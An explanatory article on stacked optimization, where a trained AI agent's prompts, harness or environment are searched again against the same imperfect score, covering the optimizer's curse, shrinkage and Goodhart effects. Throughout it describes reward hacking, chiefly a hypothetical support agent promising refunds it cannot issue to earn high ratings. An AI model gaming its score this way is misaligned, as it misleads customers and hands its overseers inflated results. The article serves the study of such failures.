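# Stacked optimization: searching deployment settings for an already trained agent

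## How a trained agent comes to be optimized a second time

An AI agent is a program built around a machine-learning model, today usually a large language model, that carries out tasks in steps. It takes in a request, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, and acts on the results. Developers often optimize such a system more than once. They first train it, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the agent scores well on some measure of success. Then they fix the weights, and they or a program they run try different instructions, tools, surrounding code and working environments and keep whatever scores best. Stacked optimization means optimizing in two or more such steps against the same or similar measures. Since the measure is nearly always imperfect, a second search may push the agent further toward behavior that the measure wrongly rewards.

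For example, a company might train its customer support agent on the star ratings that customers leave at the end of a chat. Some months later, an engineer might write forty versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), test each on a few hundred chats, and deploy the one with the highest average rating. The company would then have optimized the agent for the same ratings twice, first by training its weights and then by selecting its prompt.

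### Two maximizations

Write θ for the weights and s for the deployment settings, meaning everything around the weights that developers can change. Let P(θ, s, x) be the proxy score, the measurable quantity that the agent earns on task x. Training starts from some initial settings s₀ and looks for

θ̂ = arg max over θ of E[P(θ, s₀, x)],

where E is the average over training tasks. The outer search then holds θ̂ fixed and looks for

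ŝ = arg max over s of (1/n) Σ P(θ̂, s, xᵢ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tasks in the selection set, whose scores decide which settings survive. Both lines are idealized, since a real search tries a few dozen or a few thousand settings and stops.

Training on human ratings usually penalizes a model for drifting away from a reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective as the learned reward minus this penalty. The prompt and harness optimizers described below maximize a score with no such penalty, but they can only bring out behavior that the fixed weights can already produce.

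The company wants customers' problems to be solved. That is the true value, which the rating only approximates, and a specification flaw is a systematic difference between the two. For example, customers rate the chat before they know whether the refund will arrive, so a warm promise of a refund earns five stars whether or not the company pays it. A flaw does damage when it changes which behavior ranks higher. If every rating were half a star too generous, maximizing the rating would still select the same behavior as maximizing the true value.

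Exploitation, also called reward hacking, is behavior that raises the proxy score through a flaw in the specification, such as promising refunds that the agent cannot issue. Such behavior counts as exploitation even if the true value stays flat. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a formal definition under which hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy lowers the true value.

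This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start optimizing for it. According to Wang and colleagues, a higher score at first mostly means better work, but strong optimization then pushes the agent toward unusual outputs. Developers built the scorer with few examples of such outputs, so superficial traits such as a confident tone can dominate the score.

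### What the outer search can change

Decoding options govern how software turns a model's probabilities into text. Temperature sets how much chance enters the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word), and top-p restricts the choice to the likelier tokens. *The End of Manual Decoding* (2025) searched first one and then the other, and found that the best values depend heavily on the task. *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference* (Wang, Liu and Awadallah, 2023) searched such options for OpenAI's GPT models jointly with the prompt template, the maximum length and the number of responses per request. Most tasks had only 20 tuning examples. On the coding test HumanEval, the tuned settings solved 52.1% of problems, compared with 46.5% for the best published result at the same running cost.

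The researchers' main measure for math problems has a flaw of the kind defined above. It gave full credit if any returned response contained the right answer, and by default the search could request up to 100 responses. A user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which response is correct, so extra responses can raise the score without helping the user. In a separate test, the researchers instead scored the majority answer, which a user could identify.

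Serving options control the machines that run the model. *SLO-Guard* (2026) tunes eight of these options in vLLM, a widely used serving engine. They include batch sizes, context length and quantization, which stores weights at lower numerical precision. *SLO-Guard* optimizes for goodput, the throughput that stays within set limits on delay. Goodput doesn't measure answer quality, so that has to be checked separately.

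Prompts leave more room for optimization. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) started one optimization run from a one-line prompt for producing a search query from a question and a summary. The run produced a page of instructions to look for documents that the first query missed, avoid paraphrasing the question, and search for the wider region when the question concerns it but the summary covers only a small parish.

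The harness is the code around a model: prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold gap in performance on one benchmark from changing the harness alone. It freezes the model and searches for the harness with the highest expected reward, which is the second maximization above. A coding agent browses a folder with the source code, scores and execution logs of all earlier harnesses, then writes new ones, whose results also go into the folder. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

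Environment search keeps the agent fixed and changes its surroundings. *Layout Design for Intelligent Warehouse by Evolution with Fitness Approximation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2019) is an early example that doesn't involve a language model. It simulates a sorting warehouse in which robots carry parcels to holes in the floor, each serving one destination. A layout assigns destinations to holes, and with 20 holes and five destinations there are about 100 trillion layouts. The researchers first wrote the problem as a joint maximization over the layout and the robots' policy (the rule that decides their moves). They then split it by settling on a policy, holding it fixed, and evolving the layout. Both parts use the same reward, a count of parcels loaded and unloaded.

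Their program kept a population of layouts, spliced pairs of them together, shuffled some destinations, ran 60 simulated robots through the results, and carried the best layouts forward. To reduce the amount of simulation, a neural network predicted the rewards of a larger reserve population. After 60 generations the evolved layouts averaged a reward of 5,646, against 5,386 for a rule-of-thumb layout and 4,757 for a random one. This was a 5% gain over the rule of thumb with no change to the robots' policy. That policy was a hand-written look-up table rather than a trained one, so the study illustrates only the outer step of stacked optimization. Simulated rewards also vary by chance, which is a problem in nearly every later search too. Zhang and colleagues note that the top layout's score could be too high until further simulations averaged out the luck.

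### From AutoML to environment search

These methods descend from AutoML, the automated choice of machine-learning models and their settings. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) used Bayesian optimization to choose among 27 base classifiers and their settings together. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores seen so far and uses it to pick the next configuration to try. In Auto-WEKA, testing each configuration required training a new model. With large language models, that became too expensive for most users, many of whom cannot change the weights, so the search moved to what they could still change. *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) still listed the automatic tuning of a finished model's inference settings as an open challenge.

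Prompt optimizers such as APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, which search over strings of instructions, appeared at about the same time. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) widened the search from text to programs by having one agent write new agents in code, using an archive of its earlier designs. Harness search followed, and *HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) returned to older AutoML methods, using Bayesian optimization to choose which harness features to switch on. Most recently, *ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to environments that many tasks share, such as a company's Slack workspace.

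### How GEPA and MIPROv2 work

Two prompt optimizers appear throughout the evidence on stacked optimization. GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) takes as input a system with one or more prompts, a set of training examples, a metric, and a budget of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system and its scoring. It works as follows.

1. GEPA divides the examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompts on every selection task.
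2. It picks a candidate to revise. For each selection task it finds the candidates with the highest score, drops any that another candidate dominates, and draws one of the rest at random, with better odds for those that lead on more tasks.
3. It runs that candidate on a small batch from the feedback set and records the model's reasoning, the tool outputs, the scores, and any text from the scorer, such as compiler errors or failed rubric items.
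4. A language model receives this record and the current prompt, and writes a new prompt for one part of the system.
5. GEPA reruns the batch. If the average score improves, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. If not, GEPA discards it.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained an average of 12.4 points with the random draw in step 2, compared with 6.1 for a version that always revised the current leader. Over six tasks, GEPA raised the model's average test score from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 rollouts per task. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000. Gains on separate test questions are good evidence that an outer search can improve an already trained agent.

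Agrawal and colleagues also ran the loop with the reward reversed, favoring wrong answers while requiring that the prompt still contain everything needed to solve the task. The resulting prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition from 76% to 10%. Changing only the wording of a prompt can greatly raise or lower a fixed model's performance, depending on what the score rewards.

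MIPROv2, from the same research community, is the second version of MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. The software library DSPy distributes it. MIPROv2 first runs the system on training examples and keeps the runs that score highly on the metric as worked demonstrations for the prompt. A language model then drafts candidate instructions from summaries of the data and the program's code, the demonstrations, and a random tip such as "be concise". Next, Bayesian optimization searches over combinations of instructions and demonstrations. Each trial scores one combination on a batch of validation tasks, 35 by default. Every five trials, MIPROv2 takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the full validation set, which serves as the selection set. It returns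 the combination with the highest full-set score.

A flawed score can affect the prompt differently in the two designs. GEPA uses a model to write new instructions throughout the search. That model receives the scorer's comments, so its instructions can reflect the scorer's quirks as well as the task. MIPROv2 fixes its candidates before it searches over combinations, but it selects demonstrations by score. In the support example, it could add five-star chats containing false promises to the prompt as demonstrations, which would encourage a habit the agent had already learned in training.

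The stack can also have more than two layers. The DSPy documentation describes feeding the output of one MIPROv2 run into another, or into a routine that tunes the weights.

### Three things that "amplifying a flaw" can mean

Suppose the support agent's old prompt averages 4.1 stars, both on the chats used for selection and on fresh ones, and the winning prompt averages 4.4 on the selection chats. Whether the search has made anything worse depends on how the winning prompt does beyond those chats, and there are three possibilities.

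A setting may be the right choice even if its score is overstated. The new prompt earns 4.25 stars on a held-out set, chats that played no part in the search, and it solves more problems than the old one, so the company chose well but reported too large a gain. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) define inflation as a setting's score on the selection set minus its score on the held-out set, and overstatement as the gain measured on the selection set minus the held-out gain. Both equal 0.15 stars here because the old prompt had no inflation. The cause is the optimizer's curse, which means that the option with the best noisy estimate tends to be worse than its estimate.

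The choice itself may instead be wasted or harmful. If the new prompt's lead was luck, it might earn 4.1 stars on fresh chats, or 3.9. Lucky leads are more likely on small test sets. When Sengupta and Wang tuned a coding agent's harness by hand on 89 tasks, the agent solved 15 with all the extra features off and 17 with the best bundle; two larger bundles solved 13 and 12. Even if the runs that solved 15 and 17 differed on only two tasks, chance alone would give the bundle both of them one time in four, so an engineer who kept it might have gained nothing.

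The remaining possibility is that exploitation itself increases. Under the new prompt, the agent assures every customer that the refund is on its way. The prompt earns 4.4 stars on fresh chats too, so inflation and overstatement are both zero, but a smaller share of refunds reaches customers. More held-out ratings will not reveal the problem, because ratings of fresh chats have the same flaw. The company would have to count refunds under both the old and new prompts, since training may already have taught the agent to make empty promises, and only the difference between the two counts is due to the second search. That difference could even be favorable if the winning prompt happened to make the agent check the payment system before answering.

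## Theory: choosing the best of many noisy scores

An outer search ranks settings by their scores on a limited number of tasks, so each score is partly luck. A different sample of tasks would give a different score, and so might a second run on the same tasks, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting's long-run score is the average proxy score it would earn over an unlimited supply of tasks. Luck alone is enough to produce the optimizer's curse, in which the top-ranked setting's measured score tends to exceed its long-run score.

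### The optimizer's curse

Suppose every measured score is unbiased, meaning that over many draws of tasks it averages out to the setting's long-run score. The highest of several such scores is still biased upward. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and argued that decision analysts underappreciated it. Harrison and March had described it in 1984, using the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between what a chosen option delivers and what the decision maker expected.

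The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives it in this form. Write aᵢ for the long-run score of setting i and âᵢ for its measured score. Let w be the setting with the highest measured score and b the setting with the highest long-run score. Then

â_w − a_w ≥ â_w − a_b ≥ â_b − a_b.

The left inequality holds because no setting has a higher long-run score than b, and the right one because no setting has a higher measured score than w. Setting b is the same in every draw of tasks and its measured score is unbiased, so the expression on the right averages zero over many draws. The winner's error, on the left, therefore averages zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that this average is strictly above zero whenever a wrong choice is possible.

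The middle expression also averages at least zero, so the top score in a search tends to exceed the actual performance of even the best setting. Subtracting the middle expression from the left one leaves a_b − a_w, the loss from not picking the best setting. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this loss regret. They separate it from the error in the winner's score because a method that reduces one well can do poorly on the other.

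Smith and Winkler considered options of exactly equal worth whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. In the customer support example, suppose the company tests forty equally good prompts on 400 different chats each, and single ratings have a standard deviation of one star. Each prompt's average then has a typical error of 0.05 stars, and the winner will score about 0.11 stars above its long-run rating.

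The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the best is chosen 73% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. At a separation of two standard deviations, the best option is chosen 92% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average.

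### How much of the winner's lead is real

Predicting the error in an actual search requires knowing roughly how much the candidates differ. Hu and Tang use a model with normal distributions. In its simplest version, a search tries K candidates. Each candidate's true effect is the change in long-run score it would bring relative to the current setting. True effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, called the spread. (From here on, s means the spread, not the deployment settings.) A candidate's measured effect is its true effect plus independent noise with standard deviation e.

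The winner's expected lead over the average candidate follows in three steps.

1. Variances of independent quantities add, so measured effects have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
2. Let κ_K be the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's measured lead is then κ_K·√(s² + e²) on average.
3. With normal distributions, the best prediction of a true effect from a measured one is a straight line with slope s²/(s² + e²). The search picks the winner from the measured effects alone, so the line holds for the winner too, and its true lead is the fraction s²/(s² + e²) of its measured lead.

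The rest of the lead is luck. Statisticians call the correction in step 3 shrinkage toward the mean. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

No simple formula gives κ_K exactly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws, with κ₁₆ ≈ 1.77, and fits a curve that gives κ₂₅₆ ≈ 2.83. The common approximation √(2 ln K) is inaccurate for small searches. For 16 candidates it gives 2.35, a third too high.

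Now take a spread of 2 percentage points and compare three searches.

| Candidates (K) | Noise (e) | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 7.90 | 1.58 | 6.32 |
| 256 | 4 | 12.64 | 2.53 | 10.11 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.95 | 3.16 | 0.79 |

Suppose each task ends in a pass or a fail. Hu and Tang point out that a task then adds noise to the comparison of two settings only if one setting passes and the other fails. If a new prompt changes the result on one task in ten, e is roughly √(0.1/n) for n tasks, which is about 4 percentage points with 64 tasks and 1 with 1,024.

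The two larger searches in the table each use 16,384 runs, sixteen times as many as the small one. Using the extra runs to test more candidates raises the true lead from 1.6 to 2.5 points, but it also increases the overstatement by the same 60%, so luck still makes up four fifths of the measured lead. Using them to test on more tasks raises the true lead to 3.2 points and nearly removes the overstatement. More candidates can be the better choice when the noise is already low. If it starts at 1 point, sixteen times as many candidates would raise the true lead from 3.2 to 5.1 points, while sixteen times as many tasks would raise it only to 3.5. This calculation assumes that the extra candidates are as varied and as good on average as the first ones.

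A developer who knows μ, s and e can correct the winner's score by shrinking it. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind and called them "disciplined skepticism". *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why they work. A candidate's shrunk estimate is the average true effect of candidates with the same measurements. Because the measurements also determine which candidate wins, knowing that it won adds no information, so picking the largest shrunk estimate introduces no bias. This holds only if the developer uses the right spread. Someone who assumes that candidates differ more than they do will shrink too little and remain too optimistic.

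In practice, developers have to estimate the spread. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, estimated it for the system prompt of a mental-health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested up to three new prompts against the current one on real users for about 48 hours. After excluding prompts that did worse on safety or flattery checks, they adopted the one with the largest gain in the share of users who returned the next day. One round produced no winner. Compounding the measured gains from the other seven rounds gave a relative improvement of 29.4%, which fell to 13.2% after shrinkage, so by their model more than half of the apparent progress was luck.

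Another remedy, which requires no model, is to score the winner again on a held-out set. The errors in the new score are independent of the choice, so on average the new score equals the long-run score. Comparing the winner's selection score with its held-out score therefore reveals inflation. However, the developer cannot also use the held-out tasks to choose the winner. If the developer uses the new scores to pick a different candidate, they become selection scores, and the bias returns.

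### Errors that candidates share

The simple model treats each candidate's noise as independent, but a search usually compares all its candidates with the same current setting on the same tasks. If the current setting happens to do badly on those tasks, every candidate looks like a bigger improvement than it really is. Hu and Tang add this shared error to the model by splitting the noise variance e² into a shared part and a part specific to each candidate.

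Shared error moves all the candidates up or down together, so it cannot change which one wins. Only the candidates' own noise can. Writing e_η for the standard deviation of that own noise, the expected overstatement becomes

κ_K · e_η²/√(s² + e_η²),

plus the average shared error, which is zero when the tasks are new. In Hu and Tang's own prompt searches, the candidates' own part made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance. If it is half in the first search of the table, the true lead rises from 1.6 to 2.0 points and the overstatement falls from 6.3 to 4.1. Scoring every candidate on the same tasks is thus better than giving each one its own.

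Smith and Winkler illustrate the reason with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because only one of the two needs to be too high. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it is right on average.

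### Whether to accept the winner

A search that starts from a working setting must also decide whether to replace it, because even the best of sixteen candidates may be worse than the current setting. Many searches use greedy acceptance, which replaces the current setting whenever the top-scoring candidate scores higher.

Suppose a typical rewrite of a good prompt lowers the score by 3 points (μ = −3), with s = 2, e = 4, K = 16 and independent noise. The winner's measured gain then averages −3 + 7.9 = 4.9 points, while its true gain averages −3 + 1.6 = −1.4. A greedy search would accept a winner in about 99 rounds out of 100, and the agent would get worse on average.

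Hu and Tang derive the rule that does best in a single round. Shrinkage puts the expected true effect of a candidate with measured gain g at μ + (g − μ)·s²/(s² + e²). The search should accept the winner only if this is positive, and with independent noise that means only if

g > −μe²/s².

In the example, the threshold is 12 points. Running sixteen times as many tasks would cut the noise to 1 point and the threshold to 0.75. If rewrites neither helped nor hurt on average (μ = 0), the threshold would be zero and greedy acceptance would be right. If they tended to help, the threshold would be negative, and the search should accept some candidates that measured slightly worse than the current setting.

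An ordinary significance test ignores μ and s, so at the usual 5% level it would always require a measured gain of about 6.6 points for this amount of noise. That is too lenient when rewrites usually lower the score by 3 points and too strict when they are harmless on average. But a developer must know μ, s and e to compute the Bayes threshold. The threshold also accounts for only the next round, and in Hu and Tang's experiments a version of it failed to beat greedy acceptance over complete runs.

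Accepting a change only when it appears to help biases its measured effect upward, even if there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a single change whose true effect is −e. The measurement error averages zero across all measurements, but greedy acceptance keeps the change only when the error exceeds e. This happens about 16% of the time, and the error then averages 1.53e. With e = 4, the accepted change appears to gain about 2 points on average but actually loses 4. For the same reason, measured effects in a log of only accepted changes are biased upward compared with those in a log of every change tried.

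### Getting worse while every step reports a gain

In the extreme case, all candidates are equally harmful, so s = 0 and μ is below zero. Choosing among them then achieves nothing, because the winner is just the candidate with the luckiest score. Hu and Tang show that if the search draws new tasks each round and accepts greedily, performance falls by |μ|·p per round on average, where p is the chance that the luckiest candidate appears to be an improvement.

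Suppose every rewrite lowers the true score by 1 point, the noise is 4 points and independent, and each round tries four rewrites. Then p, the chance that a round accepts a harmful rewrite, is 87%. Over 20 rounds the agent would lose about 17 points, even though each accepted change would show a measured gain, averaging more than 3 points. Trying more rewrites per round makes this worse, and with 16 the search would accept a harmful change nearly every time. Reducing the noise to 1 point helps only partly, since p is still 50% with four rewrites.

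Hu and Tang compare this drift to slightly harmful mutations in population genetics. Their result assumes that the harm per change and the noise stay the same from round to round. A real search would probably decline less steadily, because a worse prompt should be easier to improve. The model is most relevant to a prompt that is already good, where most rewrites do some damage and a small test set is not enough to distinguish between them.

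### Reusing one selection set

The formulas so far assume that every decision uses new tasks. Most optimizers, including GEPA, instead score candidates on one selection set throughout the run. After the first acceptance, the current setting has been chosen partly because of luck on those tasks, and its score still includes that luck.

For instance, a prompt with a long-run score of 60% may have been chosen because it scored 66% on the selection set. If a rewrite with a long-run score of 63% also scores 63% there, the search rejects it, even though it would probably beat the current prompt on new tasks. A harmful rewrite must also overcome the current prompt's 6 points of luck, so that luck works like the acceptance threshold described above, except that nobody chose its size. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It can protect the agent from bad changes, but it can also keep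 a lucky prompt in place when the search finds a better one.

The height of the hurdle depends on how much luck the rewrites share with the old instructions. A rewrite that keeps most of the old wording may well pass the same tasks by chance, in which case the shared luck cancels and the hurdle is lower. The model that writes the candidates may also see failures from the selection set and tailor its instructions to those tasks, in which case the candidates' errors no longer average zero. Hu and Tang therefore offer no formula for reused sets. Their experiments are consistent with lock-in but do not isolate it as the cause.

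Reusing the same tasks limits drift. If tasks are pass or fail and scoring is repeatable, each change a greedy search accepts must raise the number of passes by at least one, so a search on 16 tasks can accept at most 16 changes. The errors in successive gains also partly cancel, leaving the final setting's inflation minus the starting setting's. This difference can still be large on a small task set.

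### Why the top score is usually still the best bet

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that the problem is the overly optimistic estimate, not the decision to choose the top-scoring candidate. In the simple model, shrinkage pulls every candidate's score toward the average by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. If the candidates come from the same distribution and have independent noise of equal size, the one with the highest measured score also has the highest expected long-run score. In the first search in the table, choosing a candidate at random instead would lose 1.6 points on average.

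In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected scores were the best guide to which option to pick whenever the options truly differed. When the differences were small or moderate, other methods estimated the winner's true value with less bias. A developer can therefore choose a setting using the uncorrected scores and report a corrected or held-out score for it.

Expected true scores can rank candidates differently from measured scores if some measurements are noisier than others, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes. Suppose one prompt scores 8 points above average after 10 tasks and another scores 5 points above average after 250. On the earlier assumption that a new prompt changes one result in ten, the noise is 10 points for the first prompt and 2 for the second. If true scores have a spread of 2 points, the prompts' expected true leads are 0.3 and 2.5 points,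 so the second prompt is a much better choice despite its lower measured score. MIPROv2 reduces the risk of choosing a worse candidate by scoring its leading combinations on the full set.

There may also be reason to expect more from some candidates than from others before any test. A complete rewrite of a long-used prompt is riskier than a corrected typo, so the same measured gain is weaker evidence for the rewrite. The current setting is not a random draw from the candidates, so even the best candidate can be a poor replacement for it.

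These results hold even without a specification flaw. If customers' ratings reflected perfectly whether the agent had solved their problems, the company would still overestimate its winning prompt, because some prompts would happen to get easier chats. This error shrinks as the number of chats grows, whereas a systematic error in the ratings would not. Selection can also cause more error than systematic bias does. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö fitted a model to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, in which the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more in total than estimated. They attributed only about 24% of the overrun to systematic bias in the estimates, and the rest to choosing the options that looked best.

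## Theory: when the score itself is flawed

Testing on more tasks removes luck from a setting's score, but not the effect of a specification flaw. We can study how such a flaw affects a search by splitting each setting's score into real quality, the flaw's effect, and luck.

### Three parts of a score

A setting's measured score is V + X + noise. V is the setting's true value, on the same scale as the score. X is the exploitation, the points the setting earns through the flaw, and is negative if the score undervalues the setting. P = V + X is the long-run proxy score, which the developer would see after testing the setting on unlimited tasks.

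Suppose V and X are normally distributed across the K candidates, and the noise is independent with standard deviation e, as in the simplest model of luck above. The same three steps then give the winner's expected lead over the average candidate.

1. Measured scores have a standard deviation of √(Var(P) + e²), so the winner's measured lead is κ_K times that amount.
2. The best prediction of V from a measured score is a straight line with slope Cov(V, P)/(Var(P) + e²).
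3. Multiplying the two gives a lead in true value of κ_K·Cov(V, P)/√(Var(P) + e²). Replacing V with X in the covariance gives the lead in exploitation.

As testing removes the noise, the winner's lead in true value becomes κ_K·Cov(V, P)/sd(P) and its lead in exploitation becomes κ_K·Cov(X, P)/sd(P), where sd is the standard deviation. If V and X are independent, the winner's total lead divides between them in proportion to their variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this proportional split for a learned reward.

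In an example with invented numbers, true value has a spread of 2 points across 16 candidate prompts, exploitation has a spread of 3 points, and the two are uncorrelated.

| Noise (e) | Measured lead | True value | Exploitation | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0 |

Better testing makes the search more effective at finding whatever the score rewards. In the table, it raises both the gain in true value and the exploitation by half. With no noise, a held-out test using the same score would confirm the full 6.4 points, although more than two thirds of them come from the flaw.

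### When selection lowers true value

The search still improved the agent in that example, but it can make the agent worse if the settings that exploit the flaw most also tend to do the job badly. This trade-off is plausible wherever exploiting the flaw and doing the job compete for the same resources. For example, a support agent that fills its reply with reassurance has less room to explain how to claim the refund. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing a limited set of measured qualities must under-invest in the qualities left out.

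If the spreads stay at 2 and 3 and the correlation between true value and exploitation is −0.8, the covariance of V and X is −4.8. Then Cov(V, P) = 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, and P has a standard deviation of 1.84. With 16 candidates and no noise, exploitation rises by 4.0 points, true value falls by 0.8, and the company sees its score rise by 3.3.

True value falls once the correlation is below −sd(V)/sd(X), which is −0.67 here. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so this can happen only if exploitation varies more across settings than true value does. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the same Gaussian case under very strong selection. They assume that true value varies more than the error, and prove that true value then keeps rising whatever the correlation.

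They also prove that as the cutoff rises, the correlation between the proxy and true value among the candidates above it shrinks toward zero, even though the average true value of those candidates keeps increasing. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A developer who finds no relation between ratings and solved problems among the five top-rated prompts therefore can't conclude that selecting on ratings was useless, because it may have helped by eliminating the other prompts.

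The search raises exploitation whenever Cov(X, P) is positive, which can happen only if settings differ in how much exploitation they produce. Whether a trained agent is more vulnerable to the second search than an untrained one depends on how training affects these differences.

### Does training on the same score make the search more dangerous?

Training on ratings may teach the agent to recognize and use whatever opportunities for exploitation its situation offers. If so, a prompt that permits the agent to discuss refunds would do little harm with an untrained agent, but a trained one would use the permission to make promises.

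A toy model shows how large this effect could be. Let X be the agent's skill at exploitation multiplied by the opportunity a setting offers, where opportunity has a spread of 1 point and is uncorrelated with true value. True value again has a spread of 2. Before training, the agent's skill is 1, and a noiseless search over 16 settings adds 3.2 points of true value and 0.8 of exploitation. If training raises the skill to 3, exploitation has a spread of 3, and the same search adds 2.0 points of true value and 4.4 of exploitation. After training, the search therefore adds more than five times as much exploitation and a third less true value.

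Training could just as well exploit the flaw so fully that the search can't exploit it further. If the agent already promises a refund in every chat under every prompt, exploitation is high but equal across prompts. The search then can't select for exploitation, so its whole gain of 3.5 points is true value. But a cap on the score can remove this gain too. If the promises earn the maximum five stars under every prompt, a prompt that also solves more problems can't score higher, and the search chooses at random.

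Some settings may also reduce exploitation. Training fits the weights to the settings in place at the time, so a learned trick may depend on the wording of the original prompt or on a particular tool. Suppose changing the prompt breaks the trick often enough to remove 5 points of exploitation from the average candidate, without affecting its true value. In the independent example, the winner regains 4.4 of those points and adds 2.0 points of true value. The company's score rises by 1.4 points, and the agent's exploitation of the flaw falls by 0.6 points.

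The score can rise in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires a separate measure of exploitation, applied to the agent before and after training and under several settings each time. Low exploitation after training doesn't show that the search is safe, since the original settings may have offered few opportunities for it.

### One maximization in two steps

A different case for concern doesn't depend on skill at all. Write J(θ, s) for the average proxy score of weights θ under deployment settings s. Training moves from initial weights θ₀ to θ̂ under the original settings s₀, and the outer search then moves from s₀ to ŝ. If both succeed on the long-run score,

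J(θ̂, ŝ) ≥ J(θ̂, s₀) ≥ J(θ₀, s₀).

Training an agent's weights and then searching its deployment settings to maximize the same score is a form of coordinate ascent, which maximizes a function by adjusting some variables while holding the rest fixed. The two steps can't reach a higher score than the best one available to a joint search over weights and settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly treats weights, selection procedures and stored text as alternative ways of constructing the system that the score evaluates. It defines amplification in a way that covers all three. Optimization increasingly favors the score's mistakes, so an error that was rare in the original model becomes common in the optimized one.

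On this view, a developer who stops training early to limit exploitation and then searches prompts on the same ratings partly undoes the precaution. The effect can be calculated exactly in an idealized case. The standard training objective is a reward r minus β times a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates its known solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the resulting model is the reference for a second step with the same reward, the exponents add, so two steps with penalty weights β₁ and β₂ are equivalent to a single step with 1/β = 1/β₁ + 1/β₂.

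If V and X are jointly normal across the model's outputs, each unit of strength raises their averages by Cov(V, P) and Cov(X, P) and leaves the covariances unchanged. The second step then adds true value and exploitation in the same ratio as the first, so stacking amounts to more of the same optimization. The second step's ratio is worse only if something changes the covariances, such as the growth in skill described above or settings that open up new kinds of exploitation. A real outer search changes settings instead of reweighting outputs, so this calculation is only an analogy for it. For instance, the search might add a tool for issuing vouchers, which the agent could use to buy good ratings, and no amount of training without the tool could have produced that behavior.

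### Searching with a different score

If the outer search uses a different score, Q, from the one used in training, selection on Q changes X, the exploitation of the training score, by κ_K·Cov(X, Q)/sd(Q). If X is unrelated to Q, the search leaves the exploitation learned in training unchanged on average, though it may begin to exploit flaws in Q.

The sign matters most when there is a trade-off. In the earlier case with a correlation of −0.8, suppose the company can select on true value itself, for example by counting the customers whose problems it solved. The best of 16 prompts then has 3.5 points more true value than the average prompt and 4.2 points less exploitation. Selecting on the flawed ratings would lower true value by 0.8 points and raise exploitation by 4.0 points.

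A second score that shares the first one's errors gives little of this benefit. A language model that grades chats may also overrate a confident promise, and then Cov(X, Q) is positive even though that grader was not used in training. Wang and colleagues describe every such scorer as a compression of what people want, in which quite different behaviors receive the same score. The benefit to the stack depends on whether the two scorers confuse the same behaviors.

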